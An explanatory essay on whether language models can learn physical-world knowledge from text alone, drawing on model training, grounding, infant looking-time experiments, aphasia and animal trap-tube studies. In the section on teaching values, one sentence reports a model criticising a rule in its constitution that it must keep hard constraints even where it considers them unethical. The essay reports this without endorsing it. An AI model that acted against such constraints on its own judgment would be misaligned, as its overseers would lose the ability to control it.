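# Can Knowledge of the Physical World Be Learned from Text Alone?

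## What the question asks

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learn mainly from written text. People and animals learn about the physical world by looking, touching and moving about, and infants learn a good deal this way before they can speak. How much of this knowledge a system could learn from text alone is a new form of an old question about whether minds need senses to think. The philosopher Chalmers (2024) recounts in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Aristotle and Hume tied thinking to the senses, while Plato and Descartes held that the intellect could work without them. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart, who would still be certain that he existed.

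Suppose someone nudges a cup off the edge of a table. A one-year-old may look at the floor before the cup lands. A crow that has knocked things off ledges may act on the same expectation, though it has no word for cups or falling. A model that has only processed text can sensibly finish the sentence "The cup slid off the table and". It can also calculate the cup's speed at impact if asked, which the child and the crow cannot do. One could say that all three know the cup will fall. Nonlinguistic knowledge is knowledge that a creature can have and use without language, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. The child and the crow have this kind of knowledge about the cup, but it is harder to name what the model has.

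Researchers disagree about whether knowledge of the physical world can be learned from text alone. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) holds that language models lack "core knowledge", the basic cognitive structures on which people build more complex skills, and that this makes their abilities less robust, though nothing in their architecture rules out such knowledge. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, started from a similar expectation. In the sentence "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke", readers take "it" to be the vase, and Trott had assumed that this requires some experience of rocks and vases. But some models trained only on text respond much as people do, though they are generally less sensitive than people to physical plausibility.

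### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, often with further training afterwards. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's internal settings to make the token that did come next a little more probable in that context. Over hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

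A network that makes "fell" likely and "rose" unlikely after "The cup slid off the table and" will have smaller errors than one that does not. So the network can reduce its errors by learning whatever regularities of falling cups appear in writing, even though nothing in the training procedure is specific to cups.

Developers then train the model further to make it useful and to shape how it behaves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists three kinds of data for this stage: examples of instructions, data for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and records of which answers people preferred. This stage makes the phrase "text alone" a little imprecise, because a reward can carry information about the world that was in no document. For instance, a person might mark down an answer because its recipe did not work.

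A text-only model is a language model trained on text, including code, but not on images, sound, video or robot data. A multimodal model learns from text and images, video or sound. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one common method, in which the model learns to tell matching images and captions from mismatched ones. As it learns, a picture of a cup and the words "a white cup" come to have nearby vectors.

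A text-only model is trained on more than prose, because text includes tables of measurements and the source code of physics simulators. Text also comes from people who have seen and touched the physical world, so the question is which parts of their knowledge a model can learn from what they wrote.

### Reference, inner structure and performance

People who argue over whether a language model "knows" about cups often mean different things by "knows". They may be asking whether the model's words refer to anything, whether its internal states mirror the structure of the world, or whether it predicts and acts correctly, and a yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

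Grounding, in the sense that concerns reference, is a connection between a symbol and what it stands for that does not run through other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem of making this connection in 1990 with a dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find more strings, but never reaches the things the strings are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five other uses of "grounding" among researchers, including the link between a word and a stored sensory image, the links among words, and the shared understanding that two speakers build up in conversation. They argue that only the sense concerned with reference captures Harnad's problem. Tying the word "football" to an image of a pitch, or to the movement of kicking, connects one representation to another, and one can still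 ask what makes the image an image of anything. On their view, pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if a text-trained model's words do refer, their reference would have to come from people's use of words for things, which leaves traces in how the words relate to each other that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

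Whether internal states mirror the world is a question about world models. A world model is an internal representation of how a situation is and how it would change, which a system can use to predict and plan. People use the term loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to pin down a minimal version that experimenters can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, w, is a real living room. A camera turns it into input; call that step α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activity. Now take a much simplified description of the room, say the robot's position on a floor plan, and call the step from room to description φ. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can read that same description off the internal activity:

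φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In the cup example, w would be a kitchen, α would be somebody writing a sentence about it, and the description might be a single number, the cup's height above the floor.

The function g has to be simple because a complicated enough one could extract almost anything from almost any activity. Li and colleagues add further conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. A world model counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not have extracted it from the raw input. This condition matters for text because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of some social and geographical facts. The model counts as emergent only if it can't be read directly off the output, as it could be if the task were to report the cup's height. It is causal if it affects what the network does, which experimenters can check by changing the internal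 state and watching whether the output changes to match. These conditions all concern the state of things at one moment. Li and colleagues leave out what would happen next if someone acted, which is most of what one wants to know about a cup at the edge of a table.

A model's performance may not reflect its inner structure or what its words refer to. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a long table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say such a program has a model of the game. A network could also represent the world well in activity that its output never uses. Reference can differ even when performance and inner structure are the same. Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers who have access only to language, one on Earth and one on a planet where what is called "water" has a different chemistry. Their inner states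 and answers match exactly, but their word "water" refers to different substances. If Chalmers is right, behavioural tests and inspection of the network can't settle what a model's words refer to unless we also ask where the words came from. For someone who wants to know whether a robot will drop a cup, inner structure and performance matter more than reference.

### Facts, perceptual structure, dynamics and skill

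"Knowledge of the physical world" also covers several things that writing may carry more or less well.

Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to learn from text. People write down that cups are often ceramic and that ceramic breaks on tile, and a reader can take this on trust, as most people do with most of what they know about Antarctica.

Perceptual structure is how things resemble and differ from one another as we perceive them. For example, orange is closer to red than to blue, and left is opposite to right. Chalmers thinks a being whose only input is language could grasp much of this structure and still not fully have the concept of red, much like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who learns everything about colour in a black-and-white room. Spatial concepts are harder to classify. Chalmers is inclined to say that part of our concept of space depends on perceiving it, but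 that a being could have a mathematical conception of space without perceiving it.

Physical knowledge also includes quantitative dynamics, meaning how fast, how far and when things move. A cup that falls 75 centimetres takes about 0.39 seconds and lands at roughly 3.8 metres per second, which anyone can work out with the school formula. The formula is less useful for a half-full cup that tips as it slides over a wet patch. A person watching has a fair idea of where that cup will land but could not explain how they know.

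Bodily skill is the ability to do something physical, such as catching an object. Chalmers gives the example of riding a bicycle, which a thinker without bodily senses might understand in theory but not in practice. Skill also depends on the particular body, so knowing how to grip a cup with five fingers is little help to a machine with two steel jaws.

A claim that text is or is not enough means little unless one says which of these kinds of knowledge it is about. Evidence that a model has one kind may not show that it has another. A model that correctly answers a thousand questions about materials has a good command of facts, but its timing could still be very poor.

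### How to read the evidence

Testing the best available model would not settle the question, because the leading models of 2026 are multimodal. Gemini 3 Pro learned from images, audio and video as well as text and code, according to its model card, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a model that reads detailed images. Some related models have also learned from robot data. Google DeepMind (2026) trained Gemini Robotics On-Device on images, text and robot sensor data, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's newest model that turns visual and language input into actions.

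So such a model's success does not show that text was enough. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) shows a general-purpose model using a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright. The model worked from camera pictures with a grid of coordinates drawn on them, and it controlled the arm with ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place". The knowledge it used could have come from text, from images, or from the engineers who wrote the commands.

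A model's failures are more informative than its successes. If a model trained on both text and pictures still gets something wrong, the text in its training was probably not enough either. That conclusion may not hold if the test was faulty, for example because the question was ambiguous, or if the control method used commands that were too coarse or too slow for the task.

A third possibility is that the pictures crowded out some of what the model would have learned from text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) notes that most earlier evidence suggested multimodal training hurt performance on text-only tasks. In a newer experiment, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), the effect was minimal, so this is probably a small correction. A failure also shows only that one model did not learn something from the text it had. More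 text, or better training on the same text, might have been enough.

Clean evidence has to come from either a text-only model or a comparison in which researchers control the training data. *Beyond Language Modeling*, for example, trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text with the same amounts of multimodal data, to show what each adds. Adding text improved the models' image generation, while the visual data made little difference to how well they handled text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) varies the mix of text a model gets before it is trained on any images, and the study of taxonomic knowledge compares pairs of models that are as similar as possible except for the visual training.

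Chalmers mentions that OpenAI tested text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 on standardised exams, and that the two usually scored about the same. But a law school exam is a poor test of what vision adds. In 2021, Yun and colleagues ran a more relevant test, comparing models trained on video or images with text-only variants of the same models on tasks that included physical common sense. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports in its review of this work that the multimodal models did not do significantly better. Those models were early and small, however, and the result may not hold for their successors.

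Trott points out that text-only models are difficult to test because, from the outside, a researcher can only put text in and read the text that comes out. To test for a piece of knowledge, the researcher must put it into words, and a model could in principle have learned the right words from other text. A high score is therefore good evidence about the physical knowledge that language can express, but not about the rest. Trott sees no way around this in principle and recommends rigorous testing anyway, with altered versions of each task to detect shortcuts. Studying knowledge that can't be put into words requires looking at the model's internal states or giving it something to move.

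### Why it matters for teaching values

Developers now try to align models largely through language, which means using written principles, instructions, feedback and explanations to get them to act on human values. Models do respond to the content of such documents. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first of its models to criticise a rule in its Constitution, the one that requires it to keep to certain hard constraints even where it considers them unethical.

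Being able to discuss a rule is different from noticing when it applies. "Do not put anyone in danger" applies to a saucepan whose handle sticks out over the edge of the stove, but only someone who can foresee what happens when a toddler reaches up will notice this. The rule does not mention handles, because people who write rules always leave such details to readers, who they assume have lived around stoves and small children. A household robot that had learned the rule perfectly but lacked this foresight would leave the pan where it was.

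## What people know about objects before speech and without it

A five-month-old cannot say what it expects a falling cup to do, so psychologists have to infer what infants understand from the few things they do well. For a long time the evidence came mostly from reaching. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that before about nine months, babies who see someone cover a toy with a cloth do not lift the cloth, although they can grasp both. He concluded that for a young infant a hidden object stops existing. But lifting a cloth to get a toy means doing one thing in order to do another, and babies of that age have trouble with such sequences even when the toy is in plain view on top of a cushion, so a baby could fail Piaget's test while knowing where the toy is.

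### The drawbridge experiments

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) devised a test that required infants only to look. It became the best-known example of violation of expectation, a method in which researchers infer what infants expect from their stronger reaction to impossible events. Researchers have since applied the same logic to animals and AI models.

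Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, sat one at a time on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A hinged wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor. It swung up and away from the infant through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back. Each infant watched this until it lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. An infant counted as habituated when its looking time over three trials in a row had fallen to half of what it was on the first three, which took about seven trials.

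An experimenter then put a yellow box behind the screen, in its path. The infant could see the box while the screen lay flat, but the screen hid it as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, at 120 degrees, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished, then returned to reveal the box in its original place. The researchers created this illusion with a one-way mirror, switching the lights in mid-movement so that the infant saw a second, identical stage with no box on it. Observers who could not see the stage timed how long the infant looked.

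The impossible event repeats the movement the infant is already tired of, while the possible event shows a new one. An infant that had forgotten about the box should therefore look longer at the possible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible one, and if they had no real preference, a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in ten thousand. To test whether infants just enjoyed the bigger movement, Baillargeon and her co-authors showed 22 other infants the same two movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants had no overall preference, though those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it at the start.

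In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants. This time an assistant lowered the box out of the way on a hidden platform, and the control groups saw no box during the test. The average looking times per trial, in seconds, were as follows.

| Infants and display | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box in the way | 29.2 | 17.7 |
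| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box in the way, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box in the way, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy in the way, fast habituators | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy in the way, slow habituators | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result for the 4½-month-olds is clear. The younger infants showed no preference as a group. A preference appeared only after Baillargeon separated those who habituated within seven trials from those who took longer. Because dividing up data after seeing it can easily produce a pattern from noise, Baillargeon repeated the experiment with new infants and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box, and the same division gave the same result. Still, the evidence for the youngest age comes from only 9 fast habituators in one experiment and 12 in the other.

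### Core knowledge

Baillargeon saw two ways to explain how infants so young could know that hidden objects persist. They might be born with the idea, or they might be born with a learning mechanism that lets them acquire it from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of things. Elizabeth Spelke, a co-author of the 1985 paper, favoured the first explanation. In 1985 she proposed that infants start life with a conception of objects as bounded things that exist continuously and move along continuous paths.

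Spelke later broadened this into the theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants start with a few systems, each for one kind of thing. In a 2007 paper, she and Katherine Kinzler listed four, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggested a fifth for social partners. The number system covers roughly telling larger collections from smaller ones and keeping track of very small sets, but not counting.

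The youngest infants to show evidence of knowing about objects were two and a half months old. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a 1992 experiment in which Spelke and others rolled a ball down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When they raised the screen, the ball was either resting against the near side of the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. The infants looked longer at the second outcome. They did not get this knowledge from being told, but ten weeks is enough time to learn something about solid objects, so the result does not prove that the knowledge is innate. Experiments on newborn chicks are better suited to that question because researchers can control what a chick sees from hatching.

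### Whether longer looking means surprise

All of this assumes that infants look longer at an event because it surprises them. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered another explanation. Infants who are used to something prefer to look at something new, but infants who are still taking it in often prefer to keep looking at it. In the drawbridge experiment, the familiar movement was the full rotation, which the impossible event repeated. If many infants were still taking that movement in, they would look longer at the impossible event without thinking about the hidden box.

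Bogartz and colleagues put both explanations into one formula. Let L be the infant's general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the screen's movement, B the effect of the box appearing or disappearing, and P the effect of impossibility. Each effect counts as a plus when the thing in question happens and as a minus when it does not. For an infant habituated to the full rotation without a box, the two test events give:

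possible event: L + S + B − P

impossible event: L − S + B + P

The second minus the first is 2P − 2S. Infants could therefore look longer at the impossible event because impossibility attracts their attention (P is positive) or because they prefer the familiar movement (S is negative). The original design alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 infants to one of three displays (the full rotation without a box, the possible event or the impossible event), then tested every infant on all three plus a short rotation without a box. Changes in the screen and the box predicted looking times well, and adding P to the formula explained almost nothing more. The 12 infants trained as in 1985 looked for 18.7 seconds at the possible event and 13.9 at the impossible one. This was the reverse of the original finding, but the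 difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the movement three times beforehand were more likely to prefer it than those who had seen it seven times.

This is a serious objection, but the formula also gives a reason to doubt it. In Baillargeon's 1987 control condition there was no box and nothing impossible happened, so the difference between the two rotations should have been −2S. It was about −1 second, which implies that any preference for the familiar movement was weak. With the box in place, the difference was 11.5 seconds. If the effects add up, as the formula assumes, most of that difference has to come from P. A critic could reply that introducing a box changes how an infant watches the screen, or that 12 infants per group are too few for this calculation. The reversed result, which also came from 12 infants, is open to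 the same doubt about sample size.

Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) made a simpler objection, arguing that infants prefer the full rotation because it has more movement. Baillargeon's controls count against this too, and Bogartz and colleagues found no such preference in their data. Baillargeon objected that habituating infants to an impossible event, as Bogartz and colleagues had done with a third of theirs, would confuse them. Bogartz (2000) answered that she had given no reason why it would.

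Later work has mostly used other displays. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies, none of them drawbridge experiments, of what 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old expect of objects and of people or other agents. For each study, it measured how much longer infants looked at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and how much longer they looked at an expected but visually new event than at the last one they had got used to. The first difference averaged 2.1 seconds and the second 1.7. The two differences did not grow or shrink with the same factors, as they should have done if surprise were only a response to new sights. Infants who habituated quickly looked longer than others at visual changes but not at impossible or unexpected events. This is good evidence that surprise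 is more than a response to visual novelty, though it fits poorly with Baillargeon's finding that only fast habituators noticed the violation at three and a half months.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Kunin and colleagues estimate it at 0.29 standard deviations, which is hard to detect in a single experiment with one or two dozen infants. One test suggested that journals had published too many positive results, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.17, but another test found no such bias.

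Measurements other than looking time have given mixed results. Pupils widen when people are surprised, but *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports that the pupil responses of 21 infants aged nine to ten months did not differ between expected and unexpected events, including events in which solid objects seemed to pass through each other. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports evidence of this ability only in the older group. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation of expectation paradigm*, defend the method and point to the variety of newer measures that researchers now use alongside total looking time, but acknowledge that their overview is not neutral between theories.

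No large replication of the drawbridge experiment has yet settled the matter. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in dozens of laboratories at once. Its first project confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them. The next three, none of which was about solid or hidden objects, found either no effect or the opposite of what was predicted. McMillan and colleagues add that larger samples do not reveal whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion. Another ManyBabies project, described in *ManyBabies 5*, studies the shift from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones, on which Bogartz's explanation depends. The ManyBabies 5 Team designed it because so much infant research relies on preferences whose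 causes researchers understand poorly.

Many different displays support the broad claim that infants have some expectations about objects within their first year. That claim is more secure than any conclusion based on the drawbridge experiment alone, or any estimate of the exact age at which infants first expect a hidden box to stop a screen.

### From looking to acting

An infant's expectation could also affect where it looks and little else. Hood and colleagues, in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, had two-year-olds search for a toy they had seen fall behind a screen. The children showed no sign of taking into account that a solid surface would stop the toy, although infants a quarter of their age seem sensitive to this kind of constraint. Children of two and a half succeeded. Searching requires more planning and memory than looking, so the two-year-olds may have had the knowledge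 but been unable to apply it. It is also possible that psychologists use the same name for what an infant has at five months and something stronger that a child has at two and a half.

The best evidence that infants use their nonlinguistic knowledge of objects comes from *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015). In the study, 110 eleven-month-olds saw objects behave either normally or impossibly, and then had a chance to learn about the objects and handle them. The infants learned more effectively about the objects that had behaved impossibly and preferred to explore them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants who had seen a toy car pass through a wall banged the car, and those who had seen it roll over a gap without falling picked it up and dropped it.

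A preference for familiar or new sights could explain why an infant picks up one toy car and leaves another, but it less easily explains why the infant bangs the car in one case and drops it in the other. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) cite such results as strong evidence that longer looking does reflect expectations. Stahl went further in the magazine and called the behaviour hypothesis testing. That may overstate what the infants are doing, since a baby might bang a thing that seemed not to be solid without having a hypothesis in mind, but the action still fits the particular way in which the object behaved unexpectedly.

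### Adults who have lost language

Another kind of evidence comes from adults with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. In severe cases, a person can neither produce nor understand sentences. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 on a man in this condition who could still identify the likely causes of events. He also passed tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, including when their beliefs are false. Varley and others later found that people with severe aphasia could still reorient themselves in a room by combining its shape with a landmark.

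Other abilities do suffer. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) cites studies in which people with aphasia did worse on nonverbal reasoning puzzles and had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks share the color red. Lost abilities are harder to interpret than preserved ones, because a stroke large enough to destroy language usually also damages nearby tissue. By contrast, if someone who cannot understand a sentence can still reason about causes, then reasoning about causes does not require understanding sentences.

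The man with aphasia whom Varley and Siegal tested had spoken and read for decades before his illness, so language may have helped build abilities that later worked without it. Lupyan and colleagues think language helped build theory of mind in this way, since people mostly learn what others are thinking by hearing them say it. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with theory of mind and with some spatial reasoning. Aphasia therefore shows that some reasoning can continue without language, but only the infant studies bear on whether people can acquire it without language.

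Brain imaging supports a separation between language and thought in healthy adults. When people read or hear sentences, regions mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes become active. Evelina Fedorenko and others have found that these regions do not respond in the same way when people work with numbers, make sense of someone's actions or take a theory-of-mind test without words. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson took this separation to show that language is primarily a tool for communication and that thought does not depend on it.

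### How much language adds

Lupyan and colleagues accept that the brain regions are distinct but deny that this makes thought independent of language. Some parts of language processing, such as working out grammar, become specialised with practice and end up in their own regions, but what a person learned through language can still shape what the other regions do. They compare this to language models, where researchers have found separate circuits for tasks such as matching nouns to verbs. The circuits that help a model diagnose a patient are probably different, but it would be odd to conclude that the model's medical ability had nothing to do with the text it learned from.

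Lupyan and colleagues argue that a language gives each learner thousands of concepts that other people have already worked out. Nearly everyone can learn number words, though very few people could invent them, and adults who lack these words struggle to represent exact quantities even if they live among people who count. In experiments, people also learn categories more easily when the categories have names, even when the rest of their experience is the same, and they get worse at learning rules when something interferes with their use of language. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that anything that learns a language well enough, whether a child or a neural network, also learns a compressed model of the world as people see it.

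None of this conflicts much with the infant studies. Lupyan and colleagues credit language with abilities like exact number, analogy and reasoning about other minds. They expect nonlinguistic experience to be enough for the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, and in most cases better than language. Knowing that a cup will fall off the edge of a table is that kind of intelligence.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) agrees that language transforms human thought but thinks it depends on earlier models of the world. He holds that brains are built from the start to form these models, estimate what different actions would bring about, and choose the actions with the best balance of rewards and drawbacks. A mouse does this with about a thousandth of a human brain and no language. In children, the models come before language and give words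 something to refer to. Language then lets people recombine the models, share them, and imagine situations that nobody has been in.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues have built small systems along these lines. The systems hold knowledge of the world in a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how situations come about and allows for chance. A language model translates what someone says into that code and does none of the reasoning. If someone says that the table is wobbling, for instance, the system might add a wobble to its simulated table, run the simulation many times and count how often the cup falls. The design shows one way for language to draw on a model that did not come from language, but not that this is the only way to get such a model. Tenenbaum doubts that learning to predict text will reliably produce one, whereas Lupyan and colleagues think that predicting enough text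 already does.

Studies of infants and of people with aphasia are evidence that people can acquire and use some knowledge of objects and causes without language. They don't show whether that knowledge can also be learned from text. Someone can learn the layout of a town by walking around it, even though a map shows the same streets. Similarly, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) needed only one sentence to state the principle that the drawbridge in their infant study appeared to violate, which is that one solid object cannot move through the space another occupies.

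## What animal tool use shows about physical knowledge

An animal that wants food it cannot reach has to act, unlike an infant who stares at an impossible event. Psychologists have long used such food problems to find out what animals know about solid things and holes, and many of the problems involve tools. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* quotes a 2011 definition by Shumaker and others, which says roughly that an animal uses a tool when it handles a loose object to change the position, form or condition of something else or of the animal itself. The animal must also be responsible for pointing the tool the right way.

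Using a tool well depends on noticing its affordances, which are the uses its physical properties make possible for a given body. An animal can use a hooked cane to drag food closer, for example, only if it can grip and pull the cane. Cummins Sebree and Fragaszy (2005) gave canes to capuchins and tamarins, two kinds of small monkey from the Americas. The capuchins discovered what the canes could do by handling them, and the tamarins did not. The researchers had predicted this difference from how much each species generally handles objects.

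### The trap tube

*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) described a problem that many researchers have used since. Four capuchins had learned to push food out of a clear tube with a stick. They then got a tube with a hole in its floor and a trap under the hole. The food lay beside the hole and fell into the trap if a monkey put the stick in at the wrong end. Each monkey had 140 tries. Three did no better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60.

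At least four explanations could account for a success like Rb's. The monkey might have inherited a routine, such as keeping food away from holes. It might have learned by trial and error, repeating whatever had worked before. It might have picked up a perceptual rule, linking the tube's appearance to an action without understanding why the link holds. Or it might have had causal understanding, knowing that food pushed over a hole falls in. These explanations overlap, since trial and error is one way to learn a perceptual rule.

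Further tests showed that Rb was using a rule about distance. When the trap is in the middle of the tube, the correct end is always the one farther from the food, so a monkey can succeed without paying attention to the trap. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave the problem to five chimpanzees. Two succeeded, and a second experiment ruled out the distance rule.

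Another control was to turn the tube upside down, so that the trap was above the food and could not catch it. An animal that understood the trap should then stop avoiding it. In several studies the successful animals kept avoiding it, and researchers concluded that the animals had only learned a rule. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) points out that an animal can still get the food while avoiding a harmless trap, so even one that understood the trap might carry on out of habit. The opposite result is also hard to interpret, because an animal that stops avoiding the trap may have learned a rule about how the tube used to look, which no longer applies.

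In 2000, the psychologist Daniel Povinelli published a simpler version of the test, done with chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee could pull one of two rakes, each with food in front of it. One rake would pull the food into a hole, and the other would pull it over a painted patch of the same size. All but one failed, and the one that succeeded did not pass the controls. Povinelli concluded that apes understand little about the physical properties of traps. He and others later argued that only humans reason about physical properties they cannot observe, while other animals rely on what they perceive.

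The tools may have caused part of the difficulty. Seed and colleagues describe a later experiment in which 20 chimpanzees also performed at chance for the first ten trials with Povinelli's two rakes. When they had a single rake and could place it themselves, 80% pulled from the correct side on the first trial, so they could not have learned to do so by trial and error during the experiment. In another study, ten apes used a wider tube that let them pull the food as well as push it. Three of them learned to avoid the trap, in 44 trials on average, and all three stopped avoiding it when the tube was upside down. They still failed the original task, in which they had to push.

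### Two traps

Amanda Seed designed a better control with Tebbich, Emery and Clayton in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006). Rooks belong to the crow family but do not usually use tools in the wild. Eight of them had to get food out of a tube with two traps, only one of which worked. The working trap had a black disc across the bottom, so food that fell in stayed there. In one version of the tube, the other trap had the disc across its top, and the food slid over it. In another version, that trap had no disc, and the food fell straight through to within the bird's reach. Seven rooks learned to avoid the working trap in one version within 30 to 140 trials, and then solved the other version immediately.

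The birds could have done all this with the rule "keep away from a disc at the bottom". So the researchers built two more tubes that contained only the harmless traps, with the same black disc visible in both. They plugged both ends of one tube, so a bird had to pull the food away from the disc and let it drop through the open hole. They lowered the other tube onto a shelf, which put any food that dropped through the hole out of reach, so the bird had to pull towards the disc instead and get the food out at the end.

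Six of the seven rooks did no better than chance in 20 trials on each tube. The seventh, a female, solved both. One bird is limited evidence, though she would have had to be lucky twice to pass by chance. According to the 2006 paper, even her success could have come from working out a more abstract rule.

Seed and others then gave eight chimpanzees a similar box, with holes that let them move the food with their fingers. All eight solved the first stage, but again only one passed both transfer tests. The whole group did, however, quickly solve a new apparatus of a different size, shape, colour and material. All but one of the chimpanzees without their experience failed to solve it in 150 trials.

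The best group result comes from New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild. In a 2009 study by Alex Taylor and others, three of six crows learned the two-trap tube. All three then solved a trap table like Povinelli's, which looks nothing like a tube but works the same way. To check whether New Caledonian crows just avoid holes, the team gave the table to eight crows that had never seen the tube, and none of them did better than chance.

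| Animals | Problem | Solved it | Passed a later control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 capuchins | one trap, pushing with a stick | 1 | 0 |
| 5 chimpanzees | one trap, pushing with a stick | 2 | 2 (distance rule ruled out) |
| 10 great apes | one trap, pushing or pulling | 3 | 3 (trap upside down) |
| 8 rooks | two traps | 7 | 1 (same disc, opposite actions) |
| 8 chimpanzees | two traps, using fingers | 8 | 1 (same cue, opposite actions) |
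| 6 New Caledonian crows | two traps | 3 | 3 (trap table) |

The controls are not equally hard, so the last column does not rank the species.

The three crows' understanding may have been quite narrow. They had learned not to push meat into a hole, but did not seem to realise that meat would pass through a hole with no base. Taylor (2020) thinks this partly supports Povinelli, because the crows seemed to understand the visible parts of the problem but not gravity. That would still be useful knowledge, much as it was useful for people to expect cups to fall long before anyone had a theory of gravity.

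### Cues without causes

The trap table changes how a problem looks but keeps its cause. Seed and colleagues also ran a test that kept the look and removed the cause. They tied food to two strings, one whole and one with a gap in the middle, and let six chimpanzees and six bonobos pull one of them. Five of the chimpanzees and three of the bonobos learned to pull the whole string. In the other condition, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a whole string and a broken one on top of it, directly above the real ones. The visible gap still showed which string to avoid, but none of the 12 apes learned to use it in 100 trials.

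If the apes had only been linking a visible gap with a lack of food, they should have learned both versions about equally well. The lid may have distracted them in some other way, but children had the same trouble. All eight three-and-a-half-year-olds succeeded when the traps were visible. When a cover hid the traps and stickers marked their positions, no child of that age succeeded, and only half of the six-and-a-half-year-olds did. Seed and colleagues suggest that using the stickers requires treating them as symbols, which children learn to do late. A text-only model has to learn about traps entirely from written words, which are also marks with no physical effect on what they describe.

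Another experiment that Seed and colleagues describe involved no tool. An ape watched an experimenter drag two upside-down cups sideways, one across an open hole and the other across a hole covered with clear plastic. One cup had food under it. Any food under the first cup would have fallen into the open hole, and the apes tended to choose the other cup. In the control, the experimenter dragged the cups while both holes were covered, then opened one. The final scene looked the same, but the apes no longer picked the right cup more often than chance. Their earlier choices must have depended on what they had seen happen, because a rule based only on how the final scene looked would have worked equally well both times.

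### Betty's wire

The most famous animal in this research was Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Oxford. Researchers were testing whether she and a male crow would choose a hooked wire or a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

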